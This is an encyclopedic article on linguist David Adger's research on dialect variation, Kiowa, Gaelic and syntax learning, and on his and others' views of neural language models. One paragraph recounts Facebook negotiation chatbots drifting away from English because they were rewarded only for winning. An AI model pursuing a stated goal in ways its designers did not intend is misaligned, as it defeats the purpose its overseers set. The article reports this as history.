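"We" is plural and includes the speaker, so it fits the plural entry, which gives "were", and two of the entries that give "was". If speakers choose among these three at random, they should say "we was" 67% of the time, which matches the rate in Smith's recordings. Singular "you" fits two "was" entries and one "were" entry, so the prediction is again 67%, and the recorded rate was 69%. "They" fits only the plural entry, and "they was" never occurred.

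The match is impressive for so small a system, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Adger already had the recorded rates when he chose the features, and a model with at most three competing entries can predict only a few simple fractions. The calculation also assumes that speakers have no reason to favour one entry over another. Adger accepts that age, social setting and other influences can shift the choice, so a wrong percentage is easy to explain away. The prediction about "they was" is more testable, because no social influence can make speakers choose an entry that is not in their vocabulary.

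The five entries can't explain on their own why Buckie speakers use "was" with full noun phrases, as in "the boys was", but not with "they", because "the boys" and "they" are both third person plural. Richard Hudson, a linguist who treats grammar as part of a general network of knowledge, questioned whether minimalism was a suitable framework for variation at all, and Adger replied in 2007.

### "Amn't" and London "who"

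A form may be missing from recordings of speech because it is impossible or because nobody happened to need it. In a larger project on Scots, Adger, Smith, Gary Thoms, Caroline Heycock and E Jamieson therefore combined recordings with judgements from speakers across Scotland. Judgements can also be unreliable in a dialect with low prestige, where people may reject a form they use because they learned at school that it was wrong.

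One of the project's puzzles is "amn't". English has "isn't", "aren't" and "wasn't", but most speakers say "I'm not" or "aren't I?" rather than "amn't", which many Scots use. In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Linguistics*, the team explained the gap with the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle. Yang proposed that children extend a rule to new words only if it has few enough exceptions. For a rule that could apply to N words, the limit is N divided by the natural logarithm of N, which allows four exceptions for ten words.

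Suppose a child is working out whether "n't" can attach to any auxiliary verb. If few enough auxiliaries are exceptions, the child forms a general rule and can produce "amn't" without ever hearing it. Otherwise, the child uses only the forms other people use, and "amn't" stays missing. A small difference in the auxiliaries children hear could therefore produce a sharp difference between neighbouring dialects without any difference in syntax. The calculation depends heavily on which words are counted, and near the limit one more exception can reverse the prediction.

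Adger worked with Jenny Cheshire and Sue Fox on the speech of young people in inner-city London, many of whom grow up among speakers of several languages. They found that speakers tended to use relative "who", as in "my cousin who lives in Leeds", for people they went on to talk about, so it was becoming a marker of the topic. Because this is a tendency in conversation, asking people to judge single sentences would be unlikely to reveal it.

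### Kiowa and Scottish Gaelic

Kiowa, an endangered language of Oklahoma, is a difficult test case for the idea that sentences have hierarchical structure. Its speakers can put subjects and objects before or after the verb, and some linguists have suggested that languages with such free word order have little or no hierarchy. Adger, Daniel Harbour and Laurel Watkins, who had written a grammar of Kiowa, argued against this in *Mirrors and Microparameters* (2009).

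Much of their argument rests on parts of the sentence whose order is fixed. In Kiowa, particles for such things as negation and how the speaker knows what is being reported come before the verb in a fixed order. Suffixes on the verb express related categories in the reverse order. This mirror image follows if both reflect one hierarchy, with the innermost category closest to the verb on either side, just as "red" is closest to "cars" in both English and Thai. The free order of noun phrases is then compatible with a fixed structure for the rest of the clause. The three authors later examined how the position of a noun phrase depends on the surrounding conversation.

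Scottish Gaelic has been useful to Adger because it marks some distinctions that English doesn't. English speakers use "is" both in "Calum is big" and in "Calum is the teacher". Some philosophers and linguists treat these as different relations, where the first sentence describes Calum and the second equates two people. Gaelic at first seems to support this view. "Calum is big" is *Tha Calum mòr*, but "Calum is the teacher" is *'S e Calum an tidsear*, with a different verb and an extra pronoun, *e*.

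Adger and Gillian Ramchand argued in *Predication and Equation* (2003) that the extra pronoun is the predicate, the part of the sentence that describes the subject. On this analysis, both sentences have a subject and a predicate, so the grammar needs no special structure for equating two things. The Gaelic pronoun *e* provides evidence that English can't, but it isn't conclusive on its own, because someone who believes there are two structures can treat it as the marker of the second.

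Fieldwork of this kind usually relies on long sessions with a few speakers. It can show that a sentence pattern exists, and so refute a claim that no language has it, but it gives a poor estimate of how much speakers vary. Kiowa has few remaining speakers, which also limits how far other linguists can check the judgements.

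## Language Unlimited and his public comments on AI

The earliest item on Adger's list of publications is "A Mechanism for Parsing Parasitic Gaps" (1987), a student paper for Edinburgh's artificial intelligence department. Parasitic gaps make it harder for a computer to parse a sentence, or work out its structure. In "Which papers did you file without reading?", "which papers" is the object of both "file" and "reading", so a program has to link one phrase to two empty positions. The second position depends on the first, so most speakers reject "Which papers did you file the letter without reading?", where "file" has its own object.

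In 1988 Adger wrote "Split Transitivity, Agreement and Unification" for the department. Unification combines two sets of features as long as they don't conflict, so a program can use it to check whether a verb agrees with its subject. For Hewlett-Packard in 1989 he wrote "Heuristic Input Redaction" and, with three colleagues, a report on dialogues for retrieving information from a computer. After that he published on linguistic theory, returning to AI only in a chapter of *Language Unlimited*, thirty years later. In the meantime he argued with other linguists about how much grammar a learner can pick up from examples, a question that matters for machines as well as children.

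### The dispute over analogy

Usage-based linguists think that people learn grammar by generalising from the utterances they hear, without an innate system specific to syntax. Many of them describe a language as a set of constructions, or patterns that pair a form with a meaning. Adger replied in 2012 with "Constructions are not Explanations". In 2015 he criticised *The Language Myth*, in which Vyvyan Evans attacked the idea of universal grammar, an innate capacity that shapes every human language. Behme and Evans complained in *Leaving the myth behind* (2015) that Adger had focused on alleged misunderstandings without properly clarifying Chomsky's framework. Adger titled his reply "More misrepresentation".

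His exchange with the psychologist Ben Ambridge made more progress. In *Against stored abstractions* (2019), Ambridge proposed that children store the utterances they hear but no general rules. In his account, when children meet a new sentence, they compare it on the spot with the stored ones and give more weight to the most similar.

In *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalization* (2020), Adger tested the idea that people learn syntax by analogy, using the sentence "Anson kept the picture in the shed". It can mean that Anson stored the picture in the shed, or that he held on to the picture that was in the shed. A learner who also knows pairs like "Jill liked the picture" and "Which picture did Jill like?" should be able to work out "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" by analogy. The question should then also have both meanings, but it can only ask where Anson stored the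 picture.

The two meanings have different structures:

- Anson kept [the picture] [in the shed]
- Anson kept [the picture in the shed]

In the second structure, "the shed" is inside a larger noun phrase, and the question phrase can't move out of it. The same is true of "Anson kept the picture that was in the shed", since nobody says "Which shed did Anson keep the picture that was in?" A learner has to compare structures rather than strings of words to see that this longer sentence is like one reading of the shorter one. Adger left open whether grammar or sentence processing rules out the bad questions, because the learner needs abstract structure in either case.

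His other argument was about possessives. He cited evidence that children don't hear more than two in a row before a noun, yet adults know they can say "my neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail" and keep adding more. No part of "my neighbour's cat's tail" looks like the whole phrase on the surface. The resemblance is again structural, because one noun phrase is inside another.

In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) told his critics that he had changed his mind and now accepted that speakers represent what they hear at several levels of abstraction. He offered BERT and GPT-3 as simulations of this. Both are neural networks, computer models whose many numerical settings come from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer writes. But he still regarded categories such as "determiner" as rough, human-readable approximations of what either kind of network learns.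 Adger's examples count against learning without abstraction, but they don't rule out a learner that builds its own abstractions from data. The noun-phrase experiments also left that possibility open.

### *Language Unlimited* and its critics

In *Language Unlimited* (2019), Adger says he aims to show that human language depends on "different oomph", not just more of the mental power that other animals have. According to Silva's (2020) summary in *Psycholinguistics*, the book argues that people can create and understand a limitless range of sentences because they group words into hierarchies and because Merge can reuse its own output. Children can't hear this grouping in speech, so Adger argues that they must bring a sense of structure with them.

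Part of his evidence comes from homesign, the gesture systems that deaf children invent when their hearing parents don't sign. These children distinguish nouns from verbs and group signs into units, although nobody has shown them a language that does so. Adger contrasts them with Kanzi, a bonobo who could respond to many spoken requests. When researchers asked Kanzi to "give the water and the doggie to Rosie", he might ignore one of the two. Adger follows the linguist Rob Truswell in concluding that Kanzi used word order but didn't group "the water and the doggie" as a unit. The book also describes how Adger invented a language for the television series *Beowulf*.

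In "A botlang", the chapter on AI, Adger argues that assistants such as Amazon's Alexa don't understand sentences as people do. They learn rules based on the visible sequence of words, whereas people use rules based on a hierarchy that nobody can see or hear.

The most specific objection to the book is about possessives. Adger argues that a child who could only extract patterns would never learn to build "Arnie's sister's neighbour's friend's cat's tail's tip's colour's brightness". *Why is language unlimited?*, a post from LuCiD, a British research centre on children's language, offers a usage-based explanation, in which a child learns the pattern [possessor]'s [thing possessed] from phrases like "Arnie's sister" and "the cat's tail". Arnie's sister can own a cat, so "Arnie's sister" can fill the possessor slot, and the resulting phrase, "Arnie's sister's cat", can fill it again.

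This explanation keeps the recursion but bases the categories on meaning instead of syntax. The post lists as an advantage that the pattern doesn't produce nonsense such as "the book's wife". But "There is no such thing as a book's wife" is an acceptable sentence, so speakers need a way to build the phrase. The explanation is stronger as a reply to the claim about innateness. LuCiD also cites homesign, but as evidence that children shape a language to fit the world and their need to communicate, so homesign doesn't decide between the two views.

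Trotzke (2021), reviewing the book in the journal *Language*, called it a "brilliant and entertaining introduction" to Chomskyan ideas but thought it too one-sided for general readers. He objected that a general introduction to language shouldn't ignore Michael Tomasello, who explains human uniqueness largely by our ability to read each other's intentions. He also doubted that a nearly incomprehensible string of possessives would persuade anyone that Merge is the source of human creativity.

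Adger compares language to alcohol, which has many uses but one chemical structure, and says that understanding the uses requires understanding the structure. Trotzke replied that drinking alcohol doesn't change its chemistry, but using a language changes its structure over time. This objection is fair, although a linguist can still study a language's structure at a particular time.

### The Serious Science talk

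Adger also discussed AI in *Language and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated talk for the website Serious Science. He probably gave it between 2018 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because he refers to experiments that match a 2018 paper and doesn't mention ChatGPT.

Adger begins with a pair of Facebook chatbots. Researchers had trained them on recordings of people negotiating over things like balls and boxes, then let them negotiate with each other. The chatbots drifted away from English, the researchers switched them off, and the press reported that AIs were creating their own language. Adger says the chatbots drifted because the researchers had asked them to win the negotiation but hadn't asked them to keep to English. He says the episode raises the question of whether AI could become so good at language that it left people behind. He answers that it could become "as good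 as us or better (whatever that means)", but that it would work quite differently.

Adger then goes through the history, starting with SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. Winograd turned what he knew of English grammar into rules and connected them to a small world of coloured blocks. A user could ask it to put the blue block on the red one, and it would. Researchers spent the next two decades trying to extend this approach, first by writing larger sets of rules and later by having graduate students analyse large collections of text so that a program could extract the rules. The systems kept breaking because nobody can predict what people will talk about.

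Voice assistants at the time of Adger's comments relied on neural networks. Adger says that when Siri is asked to play Rachmaninoff, it handles the sounds well but is "pretty bad" at the grammar. It takes the keywords and guesses the most likely request, a strategy sometimes called "semantic soup".

Newer systems, such as the one behind Google Translate, also used the probability that one word follows another. After "the cat sat on the", "mat" is likely, "cloud" is less likely and "independence" is very unlikely. Another "the" is even less likely, but an extremely improbable sentence can still be English. Adger points out that "the cat sat on the the" makes sense if the cat is sitting on a page with the word "the" printed on it.

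The most advanced networks Adger discusses are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which keep a record of earlier words. He illustrates their advantage with "the foxes in my greenhouse are jumping around". The noun closest to the verb is "greenhouse", which is singular, but the verb has to agree with "foxes". A system that used only the nearest noun would produce "is". Adger says that LSTMs can get this right, which had always been difficult for neural networks. But he cites experiments in which Tal Linzen found that networks and people make different mistakes, and he concludes that "what's going on deep down" is also different.

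### Mistakes in agreement

Adger doesn't name a particular study, but his description best fits Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They recruited 384 English speakers online and showed them the beginnings of sentences, such as these:

- The demo tape from the popular rock singers…
- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers…

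The participants chose "is" or "are" to continue the sentence. The correct answer is "is", but the plural "singers" can mislead people. Each participant saw 32 test items and 56 fillers. A third of the participants had unlimited time, and the rest had to answer within 1.5 seconds.

Linzen and Leonard gave the same test to 20 smaller and 20 larger LSTMs. They had trained the networks on about 1.27 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural.

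People and networks both made more mistakes when the intervening noun differed in number from the subject, and both had more trouble with a singular subject and a plural distractor than the reverse. They differed on relative clauses, such as "that promoted the rock singers". People made somewhat fewer mistakes with these than with prepositional phrases, such as "from the popular rock singers", while the networks made many more. In their worst condition, the smaller networks were wrong 30% of the time and the larger ones 24%. People were wrong about 23% of the time on the same kind of item, so the evidence for a difference lies more in the pattern of errors than in the totals.

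A second experiment, with 144 people, used sentences such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees…". Only the noun nearer the subject mattered for people, but the networks did worse with two plural nouns than with one. Further tests suggested that the networks were relying on the plausible but flawed rule of thumb that relative clauses are usually short.

The foxes sentence is therefore an easy case. Its subject is plural, and the greenhouse is in a prepositional phrase, which these networks could mostly ignore. Adger's conclusion depends on the harder sentences with relative clauses. It also depends on small networks that Linzen and Leonard had trained for this one task, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to large language models.

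Newer models behave more like people on some of these sentences. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. They measured how unexpected each verb was to a model, using its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Each extra bit of surprisal means the model gave the word half the probability. For sentences like "The slogan on the poster was designed", correct verbs averaged 5.5 bits and incorrect ones 11.3, so the models gave incorrect verbs roughly a fiftieth of the probability. When the noun before the verb was plural, as in "The slogan on the posters were", the incorrect verb's surprisal fell by 2.4 bits. People also read the verb faster in such sentences, and all eleven models reproduced this effect.

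Models again had trouble with relative clauses when von der Malsburg and Padó tested them on examples like "the marines that the officer was praising", where the distractor, "marines", is outside the clause. The models' results differed, and none reproduced the human pattern. This supports Adger's claim that networks process sentences differently from people, and extends it to a newer kind of network. But the researchers tested only models with at most four billion numerical settings, far fewer than the leading systems have, because earlier work had found that mid-sized models match human reading times best. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) adds that language models struggle with agreement in some of the complex structures that people also find hard, perhaps because the models rely on specific patterns instead of a general rule.

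The largest models are now fluent enough that researchers also test them with puzzles about grammar. One team asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both an alien creature and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, weren't sure how to answer, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and explained how it could change if the verb worked differently. They don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts, but they think today's leading models plainly show mastery of ordinary language, so Adger's "as good as us" has largely come true.

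### Language models and linguistic theory

Adger seems to have published nothing about ChatGPT or its successors, though he may have mentioned them on his blog or in interviews. Other generative linguists have written a good deal about them, but their opinions aren't evidence of his. His earlier arguments can still be tested, and some researchers have tested theories of the kind he teaches.

In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) looked at why English speakers say "someone rolled the ball" but not "someone laughed the man". They asked a version of GPT-3 to rate such sentences and alternatives like "someone made the man laugh". For each verb, they calculated how much higher the model rated one version than the other. These differences correlated with those from human raters at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect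 match.

Ambridge and Blything discuss several rival theories, including the one in *Core Syntax*, where the features on "laugh" don't allow an object of this kind. This gives the right yes-or-no answer but doesn't predict that speakers will find one bad sentence worse than another. Ambridge and Blything think the model does better because it captures hundreds of small differences between verbs, which linguists leave out to keep their theories easy to understand.

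The correlation is high, but Adger's features were never meant to produce ratings, so the test didn't compare two sets of numerical predictions. It also concerns what individual verbs allow, which every theory has to record somehow, and doesn't cover islands or questions like the one about Anson's shed. Ambridge and Blything themselves limit their claim to this area, and note that the models need far more text than a child hears. In *Large Language Models*, Müller (2025) argues that the models don't refute Chomsky's theories, because they differ from brains in many ways, but that their success makes innate grammar less plausible.

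The wider argument takes up much of an issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, in which 25 commentaries respond to *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026). One of them, *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025), calls the models "useless for linguistics" because they use probabilities and vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas human language comes from a system in the mind that generates hierarchical structures. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) objects to judging the models by how well they fit one theory of language.

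Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system that learns from strings can represent more than strings. Children hear sound, but nobody concludes that they can only learn patterns of sound. They also argue that probability and hierarchy are compatible, since linguists have long had grammars that assign probabilities to tree structures. As for data, they say that many of the models linguists study are small enough to train at home for about 36 cents of electricity.

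Futrell and Mahowald also cite experiments that bear on Adger's claim that machines learn rules about visible sequences. To turn "The dog that can swim is barking" into a question, an English speaker moves "is", the auxiliary of the main clause, not "can", which comes first. In 2018 researchers found that recurrent networks learned the wrong rule, based on word order. In 2025 another team used the same data with a more realistic training task, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. Other researchers have found signs of hierarchy inside language models and have changed a model's internal states to check that these affect its output. Models can still parse sentences incorrectly, as Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge, but the claim in *Language Unlimited* is too strong as a general description of current models.

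The evidence about people is also less clear-cut than Adger's book suggests. He argues that people can't see patterns based on the sequence of words, but Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Models don't treat all patterns alike either. In work with Julie Kallini and others, Futrell and Mahowald found that a language model learned English more easily than any of the impossible variants they tried.

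Futrell and Mahowald conclude that innate biases may well exist but needn't be strict or specific to language. They see the models as a success for usage-based linguistics, which had long struggled to explain how learning from word patterns could produce hierarchy. They also acknowledge that the models may succeed because they have learned structures like those in generative grammar, which they say would be a "striking victory" for that tradition. Researchers are now looking for such structures inside the models and training smaller models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears.
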